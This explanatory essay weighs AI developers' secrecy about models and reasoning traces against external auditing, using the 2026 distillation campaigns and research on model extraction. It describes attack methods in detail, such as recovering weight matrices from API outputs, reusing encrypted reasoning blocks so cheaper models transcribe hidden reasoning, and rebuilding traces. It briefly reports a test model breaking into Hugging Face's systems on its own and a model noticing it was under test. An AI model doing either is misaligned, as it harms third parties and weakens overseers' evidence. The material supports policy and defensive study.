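# When protecting a developer's AI model conflicts with protecting the public

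## What developers protect and what outsiders need to see

Companies that sell access to advanced AI models usually keep the models themselves secret. They hold the model on their own computers, show customers only part of what it produces, forbid copying and publish little about how they built it. This protects an expensive asset from rivals. It can also protect the public, because someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards. But customers, auditors and academic researchers find faults in a model by looking at much the same things that someone copying it would want to see, so measures to prevent copying can also make faults harder to find.

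### The model and the interface

A large language model is a calculation that scores every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The computer turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and combines those lists, layer after layer, with billions of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the scores fit the training data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on models that take exceptional amounts of computing power to train, similarly defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

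Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Training produces a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning, until it does things the developer had taught it to refuse.

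Most customers never touch those files. They reach the model through an API, an interface that connects their software to the provider's computers. The customer's program sends a request, and the provider runs the model, returns an answer and bills the customer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such services as exposing only inputs and outputs, while the weights and the design stay behind the interface. The provider decides what to return, which may be text alone or text with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next token.

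### Ways to take a model

The crudest way to take a model is to steal its weights. An intruder or employee who copies the files has an exact copy of the model. California's law therefore requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders.

An attacker can extract a model without breaking in, by sending queries through the interface and working backwards from the replies. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploits the model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix W to produce one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h is typically a few thousand, so the replies can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects more than h replies and stacks them in a table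 can count those directions with standard linear algebra, and that number is the model's internal width. The same table yields W itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. On a range of open-source models, the error in the recovered matrix was 100 to 500 times smaller than the error of random weights.

That is only one of a model's many matrices. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete Transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times over. Their largest block had 1,049,088 parameters, for which the attack needed between a quarter and a half of a query per parameter. The reconstructed block's outputs differed from the original's by less than one percent, even in the coarsest number format. The attack produced a working copy of the block rather than its original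 weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

The conditions favored the attackers, though. The block was synthetic, and the attackers knew its architecture, could feed it arbitrary lists of numbers, and could read its full numerical output. A customer of a commercial API sends text and receives text, with dozens of blocks between the input and the output.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without needing its weights. The copyist sends a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to answer the same way. Zhao and colleagues call the result a substitute model, measure its success by its fidelity to the target, and class the procedure as a kind of extraction. They cite work that used minimal resources to reproduce performance like that of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller,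 cheaper ones, so the technique is not improper in itself. It is called "adversarial distillation" when the provider has forbidden it. A provider can make it slower or easier to detect but cannot rule it out, because the copyist needs only the answers, which are the product the provider offers.

### How much an evaluator can see

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests or audits a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts evaluators' access into grades, with names taken from software testing. The differences are easiest to see in the search for a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets the model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse.

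With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. That is enough to write prompts by hand and see which ones work, or to give the model a fixed set of test questions and mark the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because the results come from the actual system, behaving as it would in use. But a refusal doesn't show how close the prompt came to succeeding, and evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

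With grey-box access, an evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as log probabilities. Suppose the forbidden answer would begin with "Sure", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.0001 under one wording of the prompt and 0.01 under another. The model refuses both times, but the evaluator now knows which wording to keep and vary. An evaluator who sees only the model's text can't use these probabilities to guide the search.

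White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers that each layer passes on while the model handles an input) and gradients, and fine-tune the model. A gradient measures how much the result would change if any number in the computation changed slightly. The evaluator can use it to calculate which words of the prompt to replace, instead of finding out by trial and error. With fine-tuning, the evaluator can retrain the model briefly to see whether this reveals a dangerous ability.

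Researchers draw the borders between the grades differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. An audit report that gives only the colour therefore leaves the reader unsure what the auditor could do. Neither set of grades covers documents and training data, which Casper and colleagues put in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues write that companies often limit external evaluators to black-box access.

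Developers have a reason to be reluctant. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that, computing costs aside, the more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system.

### Who has a stake

The developer wants to recover its investment and, often, to keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it. Paying users want to know that the service works as advertised and that the model they use today is the one they tested last month. They have some leverage because they can complain or switch providers.

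Third parties have no such leverage. They are people affected by a model they do not use, such as a job applicant when an employer uses a model to rank CVs. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Companies can be third parties too. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing acted on its own and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026).

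Such people and firms depend on others to look on their behalf, and those others have different powers. External evaluators mostly work under voluntary agreements, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer can walk away without consequence if it dislikes an evaluator's proposed terms. Regulators can compel developers to disclose information. California, for example, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

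Developers can give different groups different access to a model. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides any access decision into which part of the model is involved, what a person may do with it, and who that person is. For example, a developer that refuses log probabilities to the public can still give them to an auditor. A good reason for withholding something from the public does not necessarily justify withholding it from an evaluator.

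### Where the needs collide

Bucknall and colleagues give the conflict an exact form. Let M be the model's owner and E the evaluator, and let I_M and I_E be the information that each of them holds. Information here covers facts, procedures, access to things such as models and datasets, and also assurances, for instance that a test result is reliable. Inside I_M lies the private set P_M, everything the owner wants to keep from the evaluator. Also inside I_M lies R_E, everything the evaluator requires from the owner to do the work. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap:

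P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The US standards agency NIST (2025) explains that researchers who study attacks on AI use "privacy" for both personal data and secrets about a model's weights or design, where ordinary computer security would use "confidentiality". Evaluators also have secrets, such as unpublished test questions. If the model's owner requires some of them (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅), each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

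The definition is all or nothing, so one shared item is enough to create a problem. It doesn't settle which side should give way, but it is useful because it focuses the argument on particular items, which differ greatly.

Activations are a hard case. Evaluators are interested in them because watching a model's behaviour has limits. *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so in ordinary use. An evaluator with access to activations can also try recording them while the model produces true and false statements, training a small classifier to tell the two apart, and then applying the classifier to the answers the model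 gave in the safety test.

The owner also has a concrete fear, which is that an evaluator could work out the weights from recorded activations. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, and the basic step in a layer is y = Wx, where x is the list of d numbers going in, y is the list coming out and W holds the weights. Suppose an evaluator records d independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, and so W = YX⁻¹. If d is 4,000, this takes 4,000 tokens of text, about the length of a magazine article. Rounding errors and inputs that resemble each other raise that number, but a complete record of activations is still close to being the weights in another form. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could let an evaluator recover internal parameters or even the weights. An owner who puts the weights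 in P_M therefore has to put the full activations there too, whatever they are called.

How much this matters depends on the test. Bucknall and colleagues accept that purely behavioural evaluations don't need access to a model's internals. A classifier like the one just described may need only the activations of a single layer, but the calculation above needs the numbers on both sides of every matrix.

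The model's version is a much easier case. Evaluators need to know which version they tested so they can compare their results with others' and tell whether those results apply to the product on sale. The two versions may differ even when the developer acts in good faith, because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a model may change a good deal in the weeks between an evaluation and the release. Developers hesitate to describe a version precisely because the description could reveal its architecture or the improvements they made after training.

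Developers can tell outsiders which version of a model was tested without revealing its design. Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier. A label such as "7F3A" reveals nothing about the design, but two evaluators who both tested 7F3A know that they tested the same version. P_M contains the design details and R_E contains only the version's identity, so the two sets don't overlap. A dishonest developer could still attach 7F3A to two different models. Cryptographic proof that the tested and deployed versions match would solve this problem, but Bucknall and colleagues expect it to take longer.

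### Protecting a model or protecting a reputation

P_M contains whatever the owner wishes to keep private, for any reason. A developer that wants to protect only its model's design can publish an arbitrary identifier for the model without revealing that design. But the model that customers like best may not be the one that does best in an audit, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that this gives an owner a commercial incentive to show the evaluator one version and sell another. An owner planning to do this would want to keep the identifier private too, because it could reveal that the two versions differ.

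Other measures serve both purposes just as well. A company that refuses to show its training data may be guarding a collection that was costly to assemble, or it may be withholding the data to defend against copyright claims. Refusing to let evaluators fine-tune a model keeps them from learning ways around its safeguards that would help attackers if leaked. It also avoids damage to the company's reputation from worrying behaviour becoming public, which Charnock and colleagues list alongside the risk of leaks.

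Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer is withholding information for security or to protect its reputation. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for OpenAI to release more detail after the Hugging Face break-in. That detail might have helped the next attacker or embarrassed the company, and nobody can judge which without seeing it. California's law lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Protecting a developer's reputation is not a permitted reason, but developers make the redactions and write the justifications themselves.

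How a developer responds to an offer of confidentiality shows whether it fears copying or damage to its reputation. A developer that fears copying loses little by letting an evaluator study the activations in a controlled setting, under a non-disclosure agreement, and publish only the verdict. Those precautions don't help if the developer fears for its reputation, because the verdict is what it wants to keep private.

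## When preventing theft also protects the public

Developers argue that preventing copying protects the public as well as their revenue. An advanced model can help someone break into computers or grow a dangerous pathogen, so its developer trains it to refuse such requests and filters its inputs and outputs. In this argument, a copy keeps the abilities but lacks the protections, reaches people who want to do harm, and lets them do things they otherwise could not. Each of these steps could be wrong, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

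The argument that preventing theft also protects the public is strongest for stolen weights. A thief can fine-tune away the model's refusals, and the stolen files don't include the provider's filters, which run on the provider's computers. The argument is weaker for distillation, because the copyist trains a different model that gains only some of the original's abilities. The large campaigns that companies and governments described in 2026 were distillation campaigns.

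### The campaigns of 2026

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training examples in bulk. Others had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek could reward its own model for good ones. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

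Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1, its best-known model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that even a third of the total would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude". A third would actually be 8 to 21 times as large, and the companies did not take equal shares. If every exchange was about the same length, MiniMax took roughly 20 to 50 times as many tokens as the R1 dataset contains, while DeepSeek took less than 4 billion, fewer than the dataset contains.

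A campaign against OpenAI that summer targeted reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from customers but passes back to them in encrypted form. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) explains that the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI noticed the first attempts on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28, when it says it stopped the operation, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. These are counts of attempts, so they don't show how much reasoning the attackers got. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the encryption itself or got into a database.

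By then the US government had made similar accusations. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies accused the companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

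Together these accounts make it hard to doubt that large-scale copying took place. The evidence about who did it is harder to check. Anthropic described its methods, which included matching request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it relied on its own records. OpenAI published no evidence for linking a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot, and told CyberScoop it was withholding details for security reasons.

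### What a copy can do

Developers use distillation on their own models because it transfers some ability. The risk to the public depends on whether it transfers dangerous ability, and how much. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, includes an experiment on this. OpenAI had a model of its top "Astra" class carry out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the Astra model's full reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that OpenAI shows customers instead. Both students then received light reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers.

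OpenAI set the students two cybersecurity tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The reasoning budget is the amount that a student may write while working on a problem. The scores, in percent, come from an article in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026):

| Test and stage of training | Reasoning budget (tokens) | Student of summaries | Student of full traces |
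|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The teacher did only permitted work, yet its full traces made the student better at exploiting weaknesses than its summaries did, at least with a large budget. So a provider that blocks only requests for help with attacks will still leak some skill at attacking. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised that student's score by 29 points, while using full traces instead of summaries added about 8. Both students had the same teacher, so the comparison shows how much full traces add to summaries, but not how much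 either student gained from having a teacher.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a result less favorable to OpenAI. It found that an attacker who continues with reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning as much with data easily obtained from current APIs as with the full hidden traces. Both results can be right, since the student models learned from different data and OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. If this finding holds for dangerous skills, it supports the fear that copies will have them, but it weakens the case for hiding traces as the remedy.

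A strong teacher may also add less than it seems to. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found clear gains in financial reasoning. But a model trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one with the more advanced teacher. An improvement after distillation therefore doesn't prove that the ability came from the teacher, though financial reasoning is a narrow field and the result may not carry over to finding software weaknesses.

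According to CNAS, determining how much the accused companies' models gained from distillation would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside analysts currently can't do this because they have neither the base models nor the data. CNAS argues instead that firms in such a competitive market would not go to this much trouble for nothing. That is reasonable, but buying answers through an API costs far less than training an advanced model, so even a modest gain could justify the effort.

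### What happens to the safeguards

A distilled model learns from the answers that its maker chose to collect from the original model. Someone who wants a model that codes well will collect good code, and has no reason to collect thousands of refusals to write malware. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* that distilled models can have strong coding abilities but little, if any, of the original's safety training.

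Yu and colleagues' experiment supports this, although the restriction they studied was censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched questions about other subjects. The models they trained on its outputs picked up its skill but showed no such increase in censorship over the American model they had started from. Refusals to help with weapons might fail to transfer for the same reason, though the experiment didn't test them.

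A copy's safeguards therefore depend on the model the copyist starts with and on what the copyist adds. Stolen weights lose their safeguards after a thief fine-tunes them. A distilled model never had the original's safeguards, but its maker can build new ones. Anthropic's argument has shifted accordingly. In February it called distilled models unlikely to retain safeguards. By October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it objected that companies had in practice released them "without proportionally robust safeguards", and gave Zhipu as an example.

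Japan's AI Safety Institute has tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3, one of the suspected copies. Anthropic said Zhipu tried to distil Claude while developing the model, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*. The institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at producing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported. That is worrying, but it doesn't establish that the ability came from Claude or that GLM-5.3 refuses less often. To test the claim about safeguards, an institute would give the suspected copy and the original the same dangerous requests and jailbreaks, then count the refusals. If the copy's weights are public, the institute would also need to measure how much fine-tuning removes the refusals, since misusers can fine-tune the copy too.

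Even if such a test found a clear gap, the cause would still be uncertain, because a company that never distilled anything can also release a capable model with weak safeguards. If distillation didn't cause the weak safeguards, preventing it would help only by making the model less capable or delaying its release.

### Who gets the copy, and what they had already

Copies can reach dangerous users through governments or through open release. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts are good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek, but weaker evidence that Claude's abilities reached it, because DeepSeek accounted for about one percent of the exchanges Anthropic counted. (OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)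 When a company openly releases a model's weights, anyone can download them, including people an API provider would have banned.

But other developers publish capable weights too, with or without distillation. If a criminal can already download a model that writes working attack code, preventing one more copy achieves little. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made a similar point about restricting open weights in its 2024 *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, noting that the risks would persist whatever the US did if other countries with capable developers did not impose similar limits.

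This objection is strong for ordinary models and much weaker at the frontier. Its strength depends on the gap between the copied model and the best one a misuser could get anyway. According to Just Security, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Some distillation took place during that period, so the gap might have been wider without it. If a model has a new and dangerous ability to find software weaknesses, stopping copies could therefore give defenders months to repair them. Defenders would gain almost no time if the model were no better than one that was free to download last year. CNAS adds that protection is hard to restore once it has failed, because other developers can distil from the first copy.

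Copies also benefit people. CyberScoop describes Moonshot's Kimi as one of several Chinese open models that offer good-enough performance for free or at low cost. Small businesses can run such models without paying for an API, and NTIA says public weights help researchers study subjects including safety, bias and interpretability. When a developer refuses researchers white-box access to its model, they can examine an open copy instead, although their findings may not apply to the original. Any estimate of the harm from copying should subtract these benefits.

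### Ownership is a separate question

The companies complaining about distillation also use it, OpenAI has sold tools for it, and the US agencies' advisory describes it as legitimate. Fortune (2026) therefore asked where theft ends and industry-standard practice begins. Just Security raises the related charge of hypocrisy, since American laboratories trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, possibly illegally.

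These are good objections to moral outrage, but not to the safety argument. A pathogen-design model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether its maker paid for a licence or used 20,000 fake accounts. By the same reasoning, an unauthorised copy with excellent safeguards may be a commercial wrong without endangering anyone. If safety were the only concern, rules against distillation would treat these two models differently. OpenAI's revised usage terms, which took effect in November 2026, don't. 日本時事新聞 reports that they forbid using outputs to build a model that would replace OpenAI's, which puts careful and reckless competitors alike in breach.

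Developers have a clear commercial motive to prevent theft. CNAS observes that their strategies depend on having better models than their rivals, so helping a competitor costs them more than the API fees are worth. Their safety claims may still be true, and a company may have both commercial and safety reasons. But a developer's enthusiasm for a protective measure is poor evidence that it benefits the public, because the developer would want it anyway. Governments also have their own interests. Much of the American case concerns keeping a lead over China and making chip export controls work, which is less obviously valuable to someone in a third country who relies on a cheap open model.

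### Weighing theft against missed faults

Protective measures can also hide faults. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that a reasoning trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run longer. The following illustration compares that drawback with the benefit, using invented numbers, and does not come from the literature.

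Let Δp be the fall in the chance that someone successfully copies the model, by theft or distillation, and H_T the harm to the public if they do, after subtracting the benefits of cheap copies. Let Δq be the rise in the chance that a serious fault goes unnoticed, and H_F the harm to the public from that fault. The measure helps the public only if

Δp × H_T > Δq × H_F

The developer makes the same calculation using its own losses. It loses sales when its model is copied. If it misses a fault, it loses customers and may be fined, but other people bear much of the damage the fault causes.

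Suppose a measure lowers the chance of copying from 30 to 20 percent (Δp = 0.10) and raises the chance of a missed fault from 5 to 7 percent (Δq = 0.02). We can apply it first to a weak model that employers use to rank CVs, then to a dangerous one that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Weak model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Public harm from copying | 10 | 5,000 |
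| Public harm from a missed fault | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Net result for the public** | 1 − 4 = **−3** | 500 − 20 = **+480** |
| Developer's loss from copying | 300 | 300 |
| Developer's loss from a missed fault | 50 | 100 |
| **Net result for the developer** | 30 − 1 = **+29** | 30 − 2 = **+28** |

The developer gains about as much from the measure with either model and will adopt it for both, but the public gains only with the dangerous one. With the weak model, a rival's copy would do little harm, while a hidden fault could deny thousands of job applicants a fair hearing. If cheap copies do more good than harm, H_T is negative, and preventing them harms the public even before counting the harm from missed faults.

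The developer's and the public's interests also diverge over the dangerous model when protection is expensive. If the measure costs $100 million to run, the developer won't pay for it, because the developer gains only $28 million. The public would still be $380 million better off. A developer left to itself may therefore protect a weak model too much and a dangerous one too little.

The result depends heavily on how well the measure works. Suppose determined copyists get around it, as Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest some will, so Δp is only 0.01. Suppose also that a fault in the dangerous model could do as much harm as a copy, which is not far-fetched after the Hugging Face break-in. The public then gains 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 and loses 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, so the measure does net harm even though the model is dangerous.

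A developer can also make hiding information from customers less harmful to the public by letting external evaluators see it. If this cuts Δq from 0.02 to 0.002 without increasing the risk of copying, the expected cost of missed faults in the CV-ranking model falls from $4 million to $0.4 million. The gain from less copying is still $1 million, so the measure now benefits the public slightly instead of harming it.

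## Hiding the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is often much longer than the answer and contains plans, intermediate results and false starts that the answer leaves out. That makes it good training material, because a student model can learn the teacher model's steps directly instead of inferring them from the answer. The Frontier Model Forum counts collecting reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now hide the raw text from their customers. This makes copying harder, but it also hides some of the best evidence of what a model is doing.

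### The encrypted block

Customers typically receive the answer, an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning and sometimes a readable summary of it. The model may need the encrypted reasoning later because many tasks take more than one request. For example, an agent (a model that carries out a long task using software tools) may need to use something at its tenth step that it worked out at its second. The provider could store the reasoning between requests, but that would take a large database and complicate the service. Instead, the customer's software sends the encrypted copy back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model to read.

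*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a block as containing the encrypted text, a header that may name the model, and a tag that the provider calculates from the contents with a secret key. If the customer changes even one character, the tag no longer matches and the provider can reject the block. Customers therefore cannot read the reasoning or edit it to steer the model.

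Providers could instead keep the reasoning themselves and give the customer only a random reference number, or delete the reasoning after each answer, which several already offer.

### Blocks that other models could read

Encryption can't hide the reasoning from the model, which has to read it. A customer who gets the model to repeat what it has just read can see the reasoning despite the encryption.

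Providers train their strongest models to refuse such requests. But in early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that a block from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google still worked in a different conversation, a different customer's account and, with some exceptions, a different model from the same company. They infer that each company used one key for everything. It was easier to get the cheaper models to comply, so the researchers used them to transcribe the reasoning of the more capable ones. At the prices then, decoding 10,000 long traces from Claude would have cost about $720.

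Only the companies have the original traces, so the researchers compared lengths instead of texts. On 120 programming problems, most transcripts had about as many tokens as the provider reported for the hidden reasoning. A cheap model generating made-up reasoning would be unlikely to match the length so often, although matching lengths don't prove that every word is right.

According to Panfilov and colleagues, the cryptographer Matthew Green warned the companies in May that blocks could be reused, but they did not acknowledge that this had security implications. The campaign against OpenAI that moved encrypted reasoning between conversations began in the first week of July. By August, after Panfilov and colleagues had reported their own findings, the companies had made changes and the researchers' attacks no longer worked.

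The newer defenses tie each block to its origin. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a page of technical documentation, explains that models from Claude Fable 5.1 onwards can read only their own blocks and those of a fixed set of other models. Fable 5.1 can read blocks from the older Claude Opus 5, but not the reverse. For accounts created since August 31, the API also checks by default that nothing in the conversation before the block has changed. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI introduced similar restrictions with GPT-6.2. The company also trained the model to refuse extraction attempts and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, including values the model passes to outside tools.

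OpenAI measured the result by having six AI models attack its own. The attackers had only the information available to an ordinary customer, and they changed their approach in response to the replies. The figures are average success rates in percent:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its launch defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0 | 0.2 |
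| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9 | 0.9 |

Both the model and its defenses changed between the two columns, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The improvement is still large. If a campaign sent 16,000 prompts, as the July attackers did in two days, it would collect about 8,600 traces at a 54 percent success rate and about 32 at 0.2 percent. Human attackers may do better than the six models, but they would have to do far better to collect a useful training set.

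Anthropic reported in October that its own classifiers had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its platform to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of its previous level. The classifiers wrongly blocked fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's account doesn't say how many legitimate requests were blocked by mistake, so it is hard to tell how the measures behind its lower rate affected customers.

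### Rebuilding the reasoning from the answers

Someone may be able to copy a model without seeing its exact reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that could have led to a given answer, a method they call trace inversion. The model learned this from open models, whose reasoning anyone can read, and the researchers then applied it to the answers and summaries of closed models.

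The researchers first tried rebuilding reasoning traces for DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces are public, so they could compare the two. The rebuilt traces were about 81 percent as long as the real ones and scored 52.8 out of 100 for words shared with them. Without summaries to work from, the score fell only to 49.0. By this measure, a provider would gain little from withholding summaries as well as traces, though the researchers think summaries make the rebuilt steps more coherent in ways that counting words doesn't capture.

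A copyist cares how much a student model learns from the rebuilt traces. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that hides its reasoning. A small student model scored 31.6 percent on a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems after training on the rebuilt traces, compared with 19.7 percent after training on traces from the weak open model used to teach the inversion. The difference must have come from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, since they were the only information the rebuilt traces added.

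Their most striking figure is less convincing. On a mathematics test, a student model trained on the rebuilt traces scored 52.4 percent, while one trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries scored only 16.4. But training on short answers can make a student worse. Another student fell from 71.2 percent to 61.0 on the same test after training on R1's answers alone. Some of the 36-point gap may therefore reflect damage that the rebuilt traces avoided rather than skill they added. Panfilov and colleagues report that this second student reached 76.0 percent after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini, less than five points above its starting score. Results on programming were weaker too. *TraceForge* (2026), a follow-up study, links this to mismatches in style and format, and tries to correct it by writing the reasoning in the style of the relevant model family.

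Javaheri and colleagues used a simpler method. They asked a small, freely available model to expand the summaries into full reasoning, without training it to do so. Their targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they also obtained the hidden traces with a version of Panfilov and colleagues' attack, then trained one student model on the real reasoning and another on the small model's imitation. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed about equally well.

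In a trial with open models, the student of the imitation was behind until reinforcement learning closed the gap. A little arithmetic explains how that can happen. Suppose a student solves a hard problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the student's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 0.0001, it has a 1 percent chance of solving the problem in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Imitating rough reasoning only has to make correct answers common enough for reinforcement learning to improve the student further. If it raises p to 0.02, the chance of success in 100 attempts rises to 87 percent. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation did more for success over many attempts, while reinforcement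 learning did more for success on a single attempt.

The student models that Javaheri and colleagues trained had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and the tasks were all mathematical. The exact reasoning may matter more for long tasks in which the answer reveals little of the work. This could help explain why full traces kept an advantage in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment. OpenAI also gave its student the summaries as they were, whereas Javaheri and colleagues expanded the summaries before giving them to their students.

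Removing more information would hurt honest customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where the steps that would help train a rival's model are the same ones a mathematician asked to see. Hiding the reasoning can therefore prevent others from collecting exact traces in bulk, but it can't hide the skill shown in the answers.

### What customers lose

Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI agents so others can repeat or study the work. Many of these records include the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from two public sites and decoded 315,320 blocks. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that let a program use a paid service. About one session in twenty contained at least one sensitive item.

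Some of the personal data belonged to people invented for benchmarks, but genuine sessions alone contained 62 service keys and 33 passwords. One common cause was a request to clean up a session before publication. The model reviewed the conversation and listed the secrets it had to remove in its hidden reasoning, which put them in the one part of the file the user couldn't check.

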